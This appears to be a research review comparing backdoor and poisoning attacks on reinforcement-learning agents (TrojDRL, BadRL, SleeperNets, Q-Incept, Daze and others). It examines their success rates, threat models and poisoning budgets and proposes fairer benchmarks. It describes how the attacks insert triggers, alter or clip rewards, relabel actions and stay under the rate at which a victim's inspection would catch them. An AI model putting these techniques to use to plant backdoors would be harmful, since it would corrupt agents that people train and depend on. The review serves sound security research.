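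For BadRL, the choice of variant may even decide the ranking. TrojDRL-W beat BadRL-M in all six tasks of the SleeperNets paper. When Vyas and colleagues ran the two attacks, which they label simply TrojDRL and BadRL, BadRL won in five Atari games and tied in the sixth. Two games appear in both papers:

| Game | SleeperNets paper: TrojDRL-W | SleeperNets paper: BadRL-M | Vyas and colleagues: TrojDRL | Vyas and colleagues: BadRL |
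|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 99.8% | 99.3% | 26.9% | 89.9% |
| Q*bert | 98.4% | 47.2% | 32.9% | 49.8% |

The tuned trigger may explain part of this reversal, but the two teams also measured success differently. On Breakout, TrojDRL's score differs by 73 points between the papers, which is more than most of the improvements claimed over it. Reading only one of the papers would give a misleading idea of how strong the baseline is.

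### Leaving BadRL out

In the Q-Incept paper a year later, Rathbun and colleagues ran TrojDRL with its forced actions but left out BadRL. They argue again that anyone can add a tuned trigger to any attack, so the tuning is irrelevant to what they wanted to test. They also say that BadRL without the tuned trigger often does worse than TrojDRL, as the SleeperNets experiments had shown. They suspect this is because BadRL poisons the states where the target action does the most harm, which are also the hardest to poison.

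Each argument is reasonable, but together they exclude BadRL. One is that the tuned trigger doesn't count because it is generic, and the other is that the rest of the attack is too weak to be worth running. As a result, neither paper tests the attack that Cui and colleagues proposed.

Omitting the tuned trigger matters more in the Q-Incept paper than in the earlier one, because Q-Incept's main experiment limits the size of rewards. The trigger changes only observations, so the limit doesn't affect it, and BadRL might have lost less under that limit than TrojDRL did. BadRL is also the only earlier attack that, like Q-Incept, uses a Q-network to choose which steps to poison. Researchers can check whether the tuned trigger is generic by adding it to every attack and seeing whether they all gain about equally.

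### The reversal under the reward bound

Q-Incept's main experiment requires every attacker to keep altered rewards within the range observed in the untouched task. Under this limit, SleeperNets failed in several tasks, although it had succeeded in every task it was tested on a year earlier. The table covers the four tasks that appear in both papers, with the poisoning budget in brackets.

| Task | SleeperNets, any reward | SleeperNets, bounded | TrojDRL-W, any reward | TrojDRL with forced actions, bounded | Q-Incept, bounded |
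|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% (0.03%) | 100% (0.1%) | 99.8% (0.03%) | 99.3% (0.1%) | 100% (0.1%) |
| Safety Car | 100% (0.5%) | 87.0% (0.1%) | 86.7% (0.5%) | 54.0% (0.1%) | 100% (0.1%) |
| Q*bert | 100% (0.03%) | 55.6% (0.3%) | 98.4% (0.03%) | 22.5% (0.3%) | 100% (0.3%) |
| Highway Merge | 100% (0.5%) | 1.5% (10%) | 57.2% (0.5%) | 1.2% (10%) | 61.6% (10%) |

Other settings changed along with the reward bound. The number of seeds rose from three to five, the target action in Breakout changed from moving right to doing nothing, and Safety Car, a simulated robot, got a different trigger. Budgets also changed, but SleeperNets did worse on Q*bert and Highway Merge even with 10 and 20 times its earlier budget, so a shortage of poisoned steps can't explain the fall.

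Two comparisons also give more direct evidence that the bound was responsible. On Q*bert, Rathbun and colleagues tested the older attacks with and without the bound at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and both succeeded much less often with it. Without it, they assigned rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 in a game whose own rewards run from 0 to 1. The Daze paper lists SleeperNets at 100% on the Atari game Frogger when the attacker has full control of rewards. The bounded version had scored 0% with the same target action and stated poisoning rate.

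Breakout was unaffected because the attack there is easy. A player can often stand still for several steps without consequences, so the target action does the agent little harm, and even a small reward makes it attractive. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong moment can lose the game at once. On Breakout alone, the bound would have seemed to make no difference.

### Is the new limit fair to the old attacks?

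It is fair to test TrojDRL and SleeperNets under a stricter reward limit than they were designed for if the claim is about a victim whose program clips rewards. An attack that needs larger rewards will fail against that victim, so the experiment has to include the limit.

The result doesn't show that Q-Incept is the better attack in general. With nobody checking or clipping rewards, SleeperNets reached 100% without changing any actions. On Q*bert at a poisoning rate of 0.03%, Q-Incept reached 98.3% under the bound, compared with 100% for SleeperNets without it.

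Researchers who impose a new limit should also adapt the old attacks to it. Rathbun and colleagues did this by choosing settings that changed rewards as much as possible, so that each attack would use the whole permitted range once its rewards were cut back to fit. They set c to 100 for TrojDRL, and c and α to 1 for SleeperNets.

Clipping altered rewards to the allowed range works well for TrojDRL, because every altered reward becomes either the highest or the lowest allowed. For SleeperNets it may backfire. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, γ is 0.9, and the next state is worth 5 whatever the agent does. SleeperNets then assigns 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 to the target action and −1 − 4.5 = −5.5 to any other. Clipping raises both rewards to 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer the target action. Setting α = 0 removes the 4.5 subtraction, so the rewards would be 1 and −1. Clipping would change these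 to 1 and 0, and the target action would still have the higher reward.

This happens whenever the next state is worth more than about 1, which is probably common on Highway Merge, where all rewards are positive and agents earned about 15 per episode. A version of SleeperNets with less cancelling might therefore have scored better than 1.5%. That probably wouldn't have changed the overall conclusion, since TrojDRL kept its full difference in reward and still scored only 1.2%.

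### Does the gain belong to the method or to the extra access?

The experiment that barred every attacker from using large rewards let only some of them change actions. Only Q-Incept can relabel actions after the episode, so its lead might come from its method or from this extra permission.

Q-Incept nearly always failed in the CAGE-2 ablation, where it couldn't relabel actions but kept its Q-network, its choice of steps and its altered rewards. This doesn't settle the question, because the ablation removed both the permission to relabel and Q-Incept's way of using it.

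To separate them, researchers would need an attacker who relabels actions at randomly chosen steps. The three-state task suggests that this simple attacker could do well. Suppose the agent takes the rival action on a fraction p of its visits to Start. The attacker adds the trigger to randomly chosen visits, relabels whatever the agent did as the target action, and raises the reward to 1. In the altered records, the target action is worth 1 + 9p on average, because the agent went on to Prosper only when it had actually taken the rival action. The rival action is worth 9, so random relabelling works once p exceeds 8/9, or about 89%.

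An agent that has learned the task will easily pass that threshold. Most of its actions are good, so an attacker hardly needs a Q-network to find good ones. Careful selection should help more early in training, or in tasks where even a good agent's actions vary a lot in value. Rathbun and colleagues don't report a run with random relabelling, so we don't know how much the Q-network contributes.

TrojDRL is only a partial answer. It controls actions without taking their value into account, and it reached 5.6% on CAGE-2, against 93.2% for Q-Incept. But the agent experiences the consequences of a forced action, and not those of a relabelled one.

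A further experiment shows how much access alone can raise an attack's success rate. Q-Incept reached 61.6% on Highway Merge, and Rathbun and colleagues suspected that its Q-network was learning too slowly. When they gave the attacker a Q-network already fully trained on the clean task, success rose to 93.4%. The method was the same, so the extra 32 points came from letting the attacker practise on the victim's task. A competing attack with that advantage could have looked like a major advance over Q-Incept without it.

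### When neither attacker has the other's access

Daze's attacker controls the simulator, while the attackers in SleeperNets and Q-Incept control the training records. No experiment can equalise their access by weakening one side, because the only ability they share is altering observations, and none of these attacks works with that alone.

Researchers can still compare the two attacks fairly by assuming an attacker who has both kinds of access. Each attack can then run unchanged, and the results show which one that attacker should use. But the results don't help someone who has only one kind of access, and an attacker with both may not exist in practice.

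TrojDRL's strong attacker is a special case because it is a company that trains the agent on the victim's behalf, so it can do everything that Daze's malicious simulator can. Daze's attacker is therefore the weaker of the two. If Daze matches TrojDRL at full strength, that result supports the claim that Daze does equally well with a weaker attacker.

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on four Atari games and described SleeperNets and Q-Incept as upper bounds for an attacker with full control of rewards. This is a sensible way to use stronger baselines.

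| Game | Daze | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 88.2% |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 99.2% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

Daze comes within 2.4 points of the best score in every game. It beats TrojDRL in three of the four games, although Rathbun and colleagues write that it does better across all four.

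Some of the baseline figures in the Daze paper may come from other experiments. The paper reports a poisoning rate of 0.3% and five seeds, but its average success and standard deviation for TrojDRL on Q*bert and Breakout are identical to the SleeperNets paper's figures for TrojDRL-W, which used a rate of 0.03% and three seeds. The earlier Breakout runs also had a different target action. Q-Incept's returns in all four games match the Q-Incept paper's results at lower poisoning rates. If the TrojDRL figures were carried over, Daze was compared with the weak version at a tenth of the stated poisoning rate, and its lead is little evidence of how it would compare with TrojDRL at full strength.

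This doesn't affect the claim that a backdoor attacker can succeed without access to the rewards. Daze has no such access and still succeeds at least 97% of the time in these games, which establishes the claim without a baseline.

On tasks with continuous actions, Daze's lead is much larger. In three simulated robotics tasks, it reached 92.4% to 98.5%, compared with 20.3% to 65.5% for TrojDRL and 0% to 7.5% for SleeperNets. But neither older attack was designed for continuous actions, so Rathbun and colleagues adapted them by making the altered reward depend on the distance between the agent's action and the target. They left out Q-Incept because it has to pick the best action from a list, and adapting it would require a separate research project.

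An attacker who can write any reward should be able to achieve more than 0%, so SleeperNets probably failed because of how it was adapted. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that reward attacks may need more inventive extensions here. The results show that Daze works with continuous actions and that a simple conversion of the older attacks doesn't. They aren't good evidence that controlling the simulator is more useful to an attacker than controlling rewards.

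In a simulated task where a robot crosses an intersection, the adapted SleeperNets beat Daze by 99.8% to 92.3%. However, its agents averaged a return of only 159 without the trigger, compared with 227 for Daze and 238 for agents trained without poisoning.

Since Daze introduces a new kind of attacker, the most informative baselines would be simpler malicious simulators. One could add the trigger and do nothing else. Another could impose random steps after the trigger whatever the agent does. A third could punish the wrong response but carry out the target action instead of skipping it. In the three-state task, the third would fail because the target action would end the episode and be worth 0, while ignoring the trigger would be worth 4.5. In games where one bad action does little harm, it might succeed about as often as Daze.

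### A corrupted buffer and edited weights

Vyas and colleagues claim that TrojanentRL and InfrectroRL are more effective than existing backdoor attacks and need much less access. They ran both on six Atari games against TrojDRL and BadRL. Averaged over the games, the results were:

| Attack | Success rate | Return without the trigger, relative to a clean agent |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 64.1% | 88.9% |
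| BadRL | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| TrojanentRL | 63.1% | 92.1% |
| InfrectroRL | 99.9% | 94.5% |

TrojanentRL's success rate was higher than TrojDRL's in one game, equal in one and lower in four. It never beat BadRL's, and on Space Invaders it was 23.5% against BadRL's 99.8%. However, when the trigger was absent, TrojanentRL's agents played better than TrojDRL's in five of the six games.

TrojanentRL would be expected to tie with TrojDRL, since it tampers with training in much the same way. The tie supports the modest claim that the attack still works from inside a rollout buffer. To show that this attacker can do as well as existing ones, Vyas and colleagues would have had to match the strongest existing attacks, but SleeperNets and Q-Incept appear only in their table of attacker permissions, not in their experiments.

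A corrupted buffer can edit stored steps, so SleeperNets running inside the same buffer would be a better baseline for TrojanentRL. If SleeperNets did much better than 63% there, as its scores elsewhere suggest it might, the new point of entry would be more dangerous than TrojanentRL's results indicate.

InfrectroRL reached a success rate of at least 99.2% in every game, well ahead of BadRL on Breakout and Q*bert. But near-perfect success is less surprising for an attacker who can edit the network directly, so the comparison doesn't show that InfrectroRL uses its access well.

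The attacks most similar to it come from outside reinforcement learning. Vyas and colleagues trace their threat model to 2022 work by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, who put backdoors into other neural networks by editing the weights by hand. A policy is also a neural network, so adapting that method would provide a baseline in which the attacker has the same access. A simpler control would disable the same neurons without adding a backdoor, to measure how much return is lost from removing them alone.

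A baseline can also serve as a check on the experiment. Vyas and colleagues tested InfrectroRL and TrojDRL against two defences, SHINE and BIRD. In the game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, TrojDRL's agents averaged 20.9 under SHINE and InfrectroRL's averaged −20.4. TrojDRL's result confirms that SHINE was working, which makes InfrectroRL's success more convincing. The comparison doesn't show that InfrectroRL evades defences better than SleeperNets or Q-Incept would.

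### Running every attack under every threat model

Most of these problems arise because researchers change the attack and the attacker's permissions together. In a crossed design, they vary the two separately by running each attack under every threat model of interest in which it can work.

They don't need a new experiment for every combination. A result carries over to any threat model that allows everything the attack did. For example, SleeperNets doesn't change actions, so its score also counts for an attacker who may change them. This is how far the published figures for Q*bert go towards a crossed design, for attackers who can edit finished episodes:

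| Attack | Any reward, no action changes | Any reward, action changes | Bounded rewards, no action changes | Bounded rewards, action changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 98.4% | At least 98.4% | Not run | At least 22.5% |
| SleeperNets | 100% | 100% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Q-Incept | Not run | 100% | Not run | 100% |

The poisoning rate was 0.03% for TrojDRL and SleeperNets with unlimited rewards, and 0.3% for everything else. "At least" marks places where another variant of TrojDRL might do better.

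Each column compares methods for the same attacker. When rewards can be of any size, the three attacks are nearly level. When rewards are bounded and the attacker may change actions, Q-Incept is far ahead. Each row shows how one attack's result changes with what the attacker is permitted to do. SleeperNets loses 44 points under the bound and gains none from permission to change actions.

Comparing only the headline results of the SleeperNets and Q-Incept papers would hide both effects. Each attack scored 100% on Q*bert, for a difference of 0. Going through SleeperNets' bounded score splits that difference into two parts:

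100 − 100 = (100 − 55.6) + (55.6 − 100)

The bound lowers SleeperNets' score by 44.4 points, and Q-Incept scores 44.4 points higher than SleeperNets under the same bound. This split between the effect of the bound and the effect of the attack could change if it were calculated using Q-Incept's score in SleeperNets' original threat model, where Q-Incept can't relabel actions. Nobody has published that score, which would help to show how much of Q-Incept's strength depends on being allowed to relabel actions.

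Filling the gaps would take little computing time. On a desktop computer with two graphics cards, Rathbun and colleagues measured 987 steps per second for TrojDRL on Q*bert and 730 for Q-Incept. Training takes 15 million steps, so five seeds need about 21 hours for TrojDRL and 29 for Q-Incept. The three missing entries would take a little over three days, and rerunning TrojDRL with forced actions and unlimited rewards would add less than a day.

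Daze would need a separate column for a simulator without access to rewards, where none of the other three attacks can run. It could share a column with them if the attacker controlled both the simulator and the training records. Kiourti and colleagues' tampered environment, which supplies rewards as well as observations, is a more realistic setting for comparing Daze with TrojDRL's weak version. Both could run there without a break-in, so the comparison would be a fair test of which one a malicious environment developer should use.

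## How can poisoning budgets be matched?

After choosing which version of each attack to run, researchers have to decide how much tampering to allow each attacker. Backdoor papers usually express this as the poisoning rate β, the fraction of training steps in which the attacker inserts the trigger. Two attacks with the same β can change very different amounts of training data, because β doesn't count every edit or measure how large the edits are.

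### Units in use

Take a training run of T steps. At step t the environment produces a reward r, which the attacker may replace with r′. Researchers have measured budgets in at least five ways:

- Poisoning rate: β = (steps with the trigger) / T
- Largest change to any reward: Δ = the maximum of |r′ − r| over all steps
- Total change: C = the sum of |r′ − r| over all steps
- Episodes touched: E = the number of episodes with at least one edit
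- Share of a fixed dataset: (edited records) / (all records)

In BadRL, Cui and colleagues cap a quantity close to β, the share of steps where the observation, action or reward differs from the original. They don't limit how far the attacker may change each of those steps.

Other units are common in work on reward poisoning, where the attacker often wants to replace the agent's whole policy and uses no trigger. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2020) limits the largest change per step and derives a threshold below which no attack can work. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi et al., 2022) measures total change and shows that an attacker who can set rewards to any value needs a total that grows roughly with the square root of the training length. A run four times as long needs about twice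 the total, so the average change per step halves.

Poisoning budgets for fixed datasets need their own units. *Mind Your Data!* (Gong et al., 2022) planted backdoors by altering 10% of the records in such datasets. On the defense side, *COPA* (Fan Wu et al., 2022) certifies how many poisoned episodes a training method can tolerate.

Some conversions between budgets give only limits. If each reward can change by at most Δ, the total change can't exceed Δ times the number of altered rewards. If every episode has L steps, then n edited steps affect at least n/L episodes and at most n.

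You also can't tell from a rate alone how many steps an attacker may poison. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues capped the poisoning rate, β, at 10% for the motorway task Highway Merge and 0.3% for the Atari game Pacman. The Highway Merge agents trained for only 100,000 steps and the Pacman agents for 40 million, so the caps allowed 10,000 triggered steps in Highway Merge and 120,000 in Pacman.

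The same poisoning percentage can refer to different data, depending on the learning algorithm. PPO, which most of these experiments use, discards each episode soon after learning from it. DQN stores old steps in memory and reuses them. When Rathbun and colleagues attacked a DQN agent, they poisoned steps after the algorithm had drawn them from memory. Their rates of 0.5% and 1% therefore appear to be percentages of the data used for updates, which may include the same step many times, rather than of the steps the agent took.

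### Equal rates in a million-step run

Suppose a self-driving car trains for a million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps. It receives a reward of 0.3 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the long-run value of a state is 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, ignoring the ends of episodes. Two attackers each insert the trigger in 10,000 steps (1%), and the car takes the target action in half of those steps.

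The first attacker uses fixed rewards, as in TrojDRL. It sets the reward to 1 for the target action and −1 for any other, which changes the reward by 0.7 and 1.3 respectively. The average change is 1.0 and the total is 10,000.

The second attacker cancels future rewards, as in SleeperNets. The car can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from later steps, so the attacker sets the reward to 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 for the target action and −1 − 2.7 = −3.7 for any other. These are changes of 2.0 and 4.0. The attacker also raises the reward of the preceding step by 0.9 times the change, which is 1.8 or 3.6.

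| Unit | Fixed rewards | Cancelled future rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 1% | 1% |
| Rewards altered | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Largest change to one reward | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Total change | 10,000 | 57,000 |

At the same β, the second attacker's total change to rewards is 5.7 times the first's. With γ = 0.99, the long-run value would be 30 and the second attacker's total would be 597,000, while the first's would stay at 10,000. If both attackers were limited to a total of 10,000 at γ = 0.9, the second could use only about 1,750 triggered steps, a poisoning rate of about 0.18%.

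The number of poisoned episodes is no more informative. An attacker who inserted 10,000 triggers at random would reach practically all 1,000 episodes, while one who filled whole episodes with them would reach only ten.

### Edits that the poisoning rate leaves out

SleeperNets and Q-Incept edit the reward of each triggered step and of the step before it, but the poisoning rate β counts only the triggered steps. At a stated rate of 0.5%, either attack may therefore alter close to 1% of rewards. TrojDRL doesn't edit the earlier reward, so at the same β it may alter as few as half as many rewards.

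Daze, the malicious simulator, has a larger uncounted cost, namely the disturbed steps with random actions that follow each refusal of the target action. In the version for which Rathbun and colleagues prove their results, a refusal always leads to at least one disturbed step. After each disturbed step, another follows with probability p. The expected number is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

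If p is 0.75, each refusal adds four disturbed steps on average. The simulator also discards the refused action, so the agent loses control for an average of five steps. If the agent refuses a fraction q of the triggers, the share of steps with a trigger or a disturbance is roughly β × (1 + q / (1 − p)). With β = 1%, q = 0.5 and p = 0.75, the share is about 3%.

The practical version replaces chance with a set number of random steps. In an Atari game, any wrong action counts as an error of 1, so with the multiplier of 8 from the main experiments, each refusal leads to eight random steps.

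Rathbun and colleagues report the share of disturbed steps for every task. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, Daze disturbed 2.0% of training steps on top of a β of 1.0%, so it interfered with about 3% in total. In the task where a robot crosses an intersection, the extra share was 2.3%. It was much smaller in the four Atari games, between 0.12% and 0.23% on top of a β of 0.3%. Agents in these games have only a few actions to choose from and find the right one sooner.

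They acknowledge that this gives Daze an effectively higher poisoning rate than the attacks it was compared with, but say that raising β for the older attacks didn't improve them, and often left attack success the same or lower while reducing the agents' normal return. If that holds at 3% on Half Cheetah, matching the total number of affected steps would not have changed the ranking. Readers could check this most easily from a plot of the older attacks' results at every rate up to 3%.

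β also leaves out the steps that Daze skips when the agent obeys the trigger. The agent gets slightly less experience than its step count implies, although at these rates the loss is at most about 1%.

### Number of edits and size of edits

In one Highway Merge experiment, Rathbun and colleagues varied β while trying to hold the size of reward changes fixed. They set α to 0, so SleeperNets cancelled no future rewards, and gave all three attacks the same fixed reward, c = 40. The table shows the success rates, with the agents' normal return in brackets as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's.

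| Cap on β | SleeperNets, α = 0 | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% (99.9%) | 4.7% (98.9%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| 0.25% | 95.1% (98.8%) | 5.0% (97.1%) | 0.3% (100%) |
| 0.5% | 100% (99.1%) | 57.2% (88.7%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| 1% | 100% (96.5%) | 73.0% (82.4%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| 2.5% | 100% (98.0%) | 92.1% (89.1%) | 10.9% (99.4%) |
| 5% | 99.9% (77.4%) | 83.9% (64.8%) | 37.4% (93.7%) |

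The labels for TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M seem to be swapped in the published version of this table. According to the accompanying text, BadRL-M never passed 40%, and a neighbouring table gives 57.2% for TrojDRL-W at the same settings. The labels here follow the text. With the published labels, BadRL-M would look far better than TrojDRL-W.

SleeperNets passes 95% with a cap of 0.25%, while TrojDRL-W needs 2.5% to pass 90%. Rathbun and colleagues describe this as a tenfold difference in budget. But the tested caps were widely spaced, so the results show only that SleeperNets reached 90% somewhere between 0.1% and 0.25%, and TrojDRL-W somewhere between 1% and 2.5%. If each attack crossed 90% only once, the true ratio between their budgets could be anything from 4 to 25.

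The sizes weren't fully matched either. According to the published pseudocode, SleeperNets corrects the preceding reward even when α is 0. With c = 40 and γ close to 1, that correction is nearly as large as the altered reward. Counting both edits roughly doubles SleeperNets' budget, which reduces its advantage over TrojDRL-W to between 2 and 12.5 times.

The same task also allows a comparison at about equal total change. Halving c while doubling β leaves the total roughly the same:

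| Setting | SleeperNets, α = 0 | TrojDRL-W |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5%, c = 20 | 98.9% | 11.4% |
| β = 0.25%, c = 40 | 95.1% | 5.0% |

Both attacks did slightly better with more, smaller edits, though three seeds per setting are too few to establish a general rule. The gap between the attacks is very large in both rows, which is better evidence for SleeperNets on this task than a comparison matched on β alone.

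Car Racing gives a different picture. The cap was 0.5% for every attack, so only the size of the reward changes varied:

| Attack | c = 5 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL-W | 18.1% | 73.0% |
| SleeperNets, α = 0 | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| SleeperNets, α = 0.5 | 29.1% | 73.7% |
| SleeperNets, α = 1 | 97.1% | 100% |

With fixed rewards, SleeperNets does somewhat better than TrojDRL-W at c = 5 but much worse at c = 10. It reaches 97% to 100% only with α = 1. Raising α from 0 to 1 doesn't change β, so comparing attacks by poisoning rate means assigning the 22.3% version and the 100% version the same poisoning budget.

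TrojDRL-W is still not the better attack on Car Racing, because its 73.0% came with a severe loss of normal return, whereas the SleeperNets agents drove about as well as unpoisoned ones. But SleeperNets relied on larger changes for its success there, and a victim who limits the size of rewards could remove that advantage.

Daze has a similar setting, the multiplier k, which determines how many random steps follow a wrong action. Rathbun and colleagues tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With β kept at 0.5%, raising k from 1 to 16 increased success from 26.5% to 98.1%. Daze alters no rewards, so the nearest equivalent of total change is the number of steps on which the simulator overrode the agent.

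### Caps and actual spending

A cap is the most an attacker may poison, and some attacks poison much less. Rathbun and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 0.001% for SleeperNets on the Atari game Breakout, where the cap was 0.03%, and 0.0006% on a Bitcoin trading task, where the cap was 0.005%.

These figures are low because the attacker stops inserting triggers whenever the current success rate is 100%, and starts again if it falls. SleeperNets often reaches 100% early in training and can then stay paused for most of the run. If the Breakout agents trained for 15 million steps, as in the Q-Incept paper, the cap allowed 4,500 triggered steps, and a rate of 0.001% corresponds to about 150.

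Rathbun and colleagues applied the same rule to TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M, so the comparison within their paper is fair. Comparing SleeperNets' 0.001% with the cap in another paper whose attacker never pauses would be misleading, because adding a pausing rule to that attack might reduce its poisoning just as much.

To pause poisoning when success reaches 100%, the attacker also has to know when that happens. A TrojDRL attacker can watch how the agent responds to each trigger. A SleeperNets attacker adds triggers only to finished episodes, so the agent never acts on them during training, and the attacker has to run the current policy on triggered observations to measure success. An attacker who controls the training machine could probably do that, but it requires more access than reading and editing stored episodes. A paper that claims the lower poisoning rate from pausing should include this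 access in its threat model.

A low poisoning rate can also be a sign of failure. On Highway Merge, BadRL-M used far less than its 0.5% poisoning budget and succeeded 0.2% of the time. It used so little because it inserts the trigger only where the target action would do the most harm, and Rathbun and colleagues say such states are rare in that task. SleeperNets had a low poisoning rate on Breakout because it had already succeeded. Ranking attacks by poisoning rate alone would put both near the top.

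How an attack calculates its budget can also affect how many triggers it inserts. The pseudocode for SleeperNets multiplies β by the length of the episode and rounds down. At β = 0.5%, an episode shorter than 200 steps would then get no trigger, and this includes the ten-decision drives from the motorway example. SleeperNets worked on Highway Merge, so the experimental code presumably handles fractions differently, perhaps by pooling episodes. BadRL's pseudocode instead keeps a running total and permits a new trigger only while the share of triggered steps so far is below the cap. At a cap of 0.003%, the attacker can insert one trigger at the start and must then wait about 33,000 steps for the next.

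Researchers who rebuild an attack should count the triggers it inserts and publish that number beside the cap. If the attack pauses, they should also say whether the poisoning rate is an average over the whole run or its value at the end.

### BadRL's tenfold saving

Cui and colleagues say that BadRL needs to poison only 0.003% of training steps, compared with 0.025% for TrojDRL, and has a higher success rate. They call this a tenth of the effort, though 0.003% is about an eighth of 0.025%. In a run of a million steps, BadRL would insert the trigger 30 times and TrojDRL 250 times.

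The reduction in triggered steps is large, but the budget doesn't include the attacker's practice in a simulator or the gradient calculations that tune a separate trigger for each targeted observation. An attacker who used ten million simulator steps to avoid 220 triggered ones would still have a budget of 0.003%. This may be sensible, since the victim can't see the attacker's simulator, but it doesn't help an attacker who has no simulator.

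The claim also combines two ideas, choosing steps carefully and tuning triggers. BadRL-M uses only the first, so its results give some indication of which one matters. On the Atari game Q*bert, BadRL-M succeeded less than half as often as TrojDRL-W with the same cap. On Highway Merge, it needed a cap of 5% to reach a success rate of 37.4%. In those tests, choosing the most harmful states increased the amount of poisoning the attack needed. The reduction that Cui and colleagues found may therefore depend on the tuned triggers, or on the version of their attack that overrides the agent's actions.

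However, this is indirect evidence. The SleeperNets experiments measured success in every state, including the many that BadRL's attacker would never choose to attack. A more direct test would run four attacks over the same range of budgets:

| | Fixed trigger | Tuned trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Steps chosen at regular intervals | TrojDRL | TrojDRL with BadRL's triggers |
| Steps chosen by attack value | BadRL-M | BadRL |

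All four attacks should have the same permission to override actions. If TrojDRL with tuned triggers also succeeded with a 0.003% poisoning budget, the reduction would come from access to gradients. If only the full BadRL did, the reduction would come from combining its components. Researchers should also state how many simulator steps and gradient calculations each attack used.

### Scoring a cap by the best result below it

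It seems natural that an attacker who poisons more steps will succeed more often, but this isn't always so. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues tested two rates in each task while keeping altered rewards within the environment's own range. In two of the Atari games, the older attacks did much worse at the higher rate:

| Game and attack | β = 0.1% | β = 0.3% | Best result under a 0.3% cap |
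|---|---|---|---|
| Frogger, SleeperNets | 45.9% | 0% | 45.9% |
| Frogger, TrojDRL | 44.0% | 4.4% | 44.0% |
| Frogger, Q-Incept | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Pacman, SleeperNets | 42.7% | 11.3% | 42.7% |
| Pacman, TrojDRL | 48.9% | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| Pacman, Q-Incept | 60.1% | 100% | 100% |

One plausible explanation is that the limited rewards left the target action worse than its alternatives. More triggered steps would then give the agent more evidence that it should avoid that action when the trigger appears.

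An attacker who may poison 0.3% of steps is free to poison only 0.1%. SleeperNets' score on Frogger under a cap of 0.3% should therefore be 45.9%, its best result at or below the cap. If S(b) is the success rate at a poisoning rate of b, the score for a cap B is

S*(B) = the maximum of S(b) over all b ≤ B

Under this rule, raising the cap can never lower an attack's score. Q-Incept still wins both games clearly, but its lead over SleeperNets on Frogger shrinks from 100 points to about 54. Rathbun and colleagues remark that only Q-Incept improves consistently as the budget grows. This helps an attacker who can't test different rates in advance, because using the full budget is then safe. But the other attacks still shouldn't be scored at a rate that no informed attacker would choose.

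The rule assumes that the attacker knows which rate works best. Most attackers get one chance at the victim's training run, so they would have to find that rate by rehearsing on a similar task. A paper can report results both with one rate fixed in advance for all tasks and with the best rate for each task. It should also test every attack at the same number of rates, because the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate how well an attack works.

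A single pair of rates gives a poor idea of the whole curve. On Q*bert, Q-Incept scored 100% at 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.05%, then 98.3% at 0.03% and only 21.1% at 0.01%. A comparison at 0.1% wouldn't show how much further the attacker could cut the budget, and one at 0.01% would make Q-Incept look like a failure. On the network-defence task CAGE-2, the curve shows that the older attacks didn't merely need a few more triggers. At four rates from 0.5% to 2%, SleeperNets never scored above 2% and TrojDRL never scored above 6%, while Q-Incept reached 100% at 1.5%.

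Daze's success rate can also fall as β rises. On Hopper with k = 4, it rose from 79.7% at a β of 0.25% to 89.3% at 0.5%, then dropped to 55.0% at 2%. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that β only needs to be large enough, and that raising it further makes training less stable.

Backdoor attackers also need the agent to perform normally without the trigger, so the best poisoning rate must keep the agent's return above a minimum. The choice of minimum can change how attacks rank. On Highway Merge, if the victim rejects any agent with less than 85% of normal return, then under a 5% cap on the poisoning rate, TrojDRL-W scores 92.1%, using a rate of 2.5%, and BadRL-M scores 37.4%. If the victim requires 95% of normal return, TrojDRL-W has to lower its rate to 0.25% and scores 5.0%, while BadRL-M scores 10.9%. SleeperNets scores 100% with either minimum.

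### Which unit to hold equal

The most useful unit is usually the one that the victim can check. Cui and colleagues justify their cap by supposing that the victim inspects observations from time to time, so that an attacker who alters fewer steps is less likely to be caught. If the victim inspects n steps at random and recognises every altered one, the chance of catching the attack is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

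where f is the share of altered steps, including any that β leaves out. With 1,000 inspected steps, the chance is about 3% at BadRL's rate of 0.003% and 22% at TrojDRL's 0.025%. For this victim, BadRL's saving matters a great deal. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of detection is already 95%, and adding Daze's disturbed steps on Frogger raises it to 99.5%.

If the victim scans rewards automatically, the budget that matters is the largest change to any reward, and a cap on the number of edits is almost irrelevant. When natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, a single reward of 40 gives the attack away, even if β is lowered from 0.5% to 0.25%. If the victim buys recorded episodes from many suppliers and vets each supplier, the number of episodes altered may be the better measure.

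Researchers who don't have a particular victim in mind can fix the permitted range of rewards for all attacks and vary the share of altered steps, counting every edit. The main experiment in the Q-Incept paper comes close to this design. Rathbun and colleagues hold every attack to the same reward range and the same β and test two poisoning rates in each task, but they don't count the corrections to preceding rewards, which SleeperNets and Q-Incept make and TrojDRL doesn't. Allowing TrojDRL twice the poisoning rate would more than make up for that. The published CAGE-2 figures include this comparison: TrojDRL reached 5.1% at a rate of 2%, while Q-Incept reached 93.2% at 1%.

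## What does an attack success rate measure, and when can two be compared?

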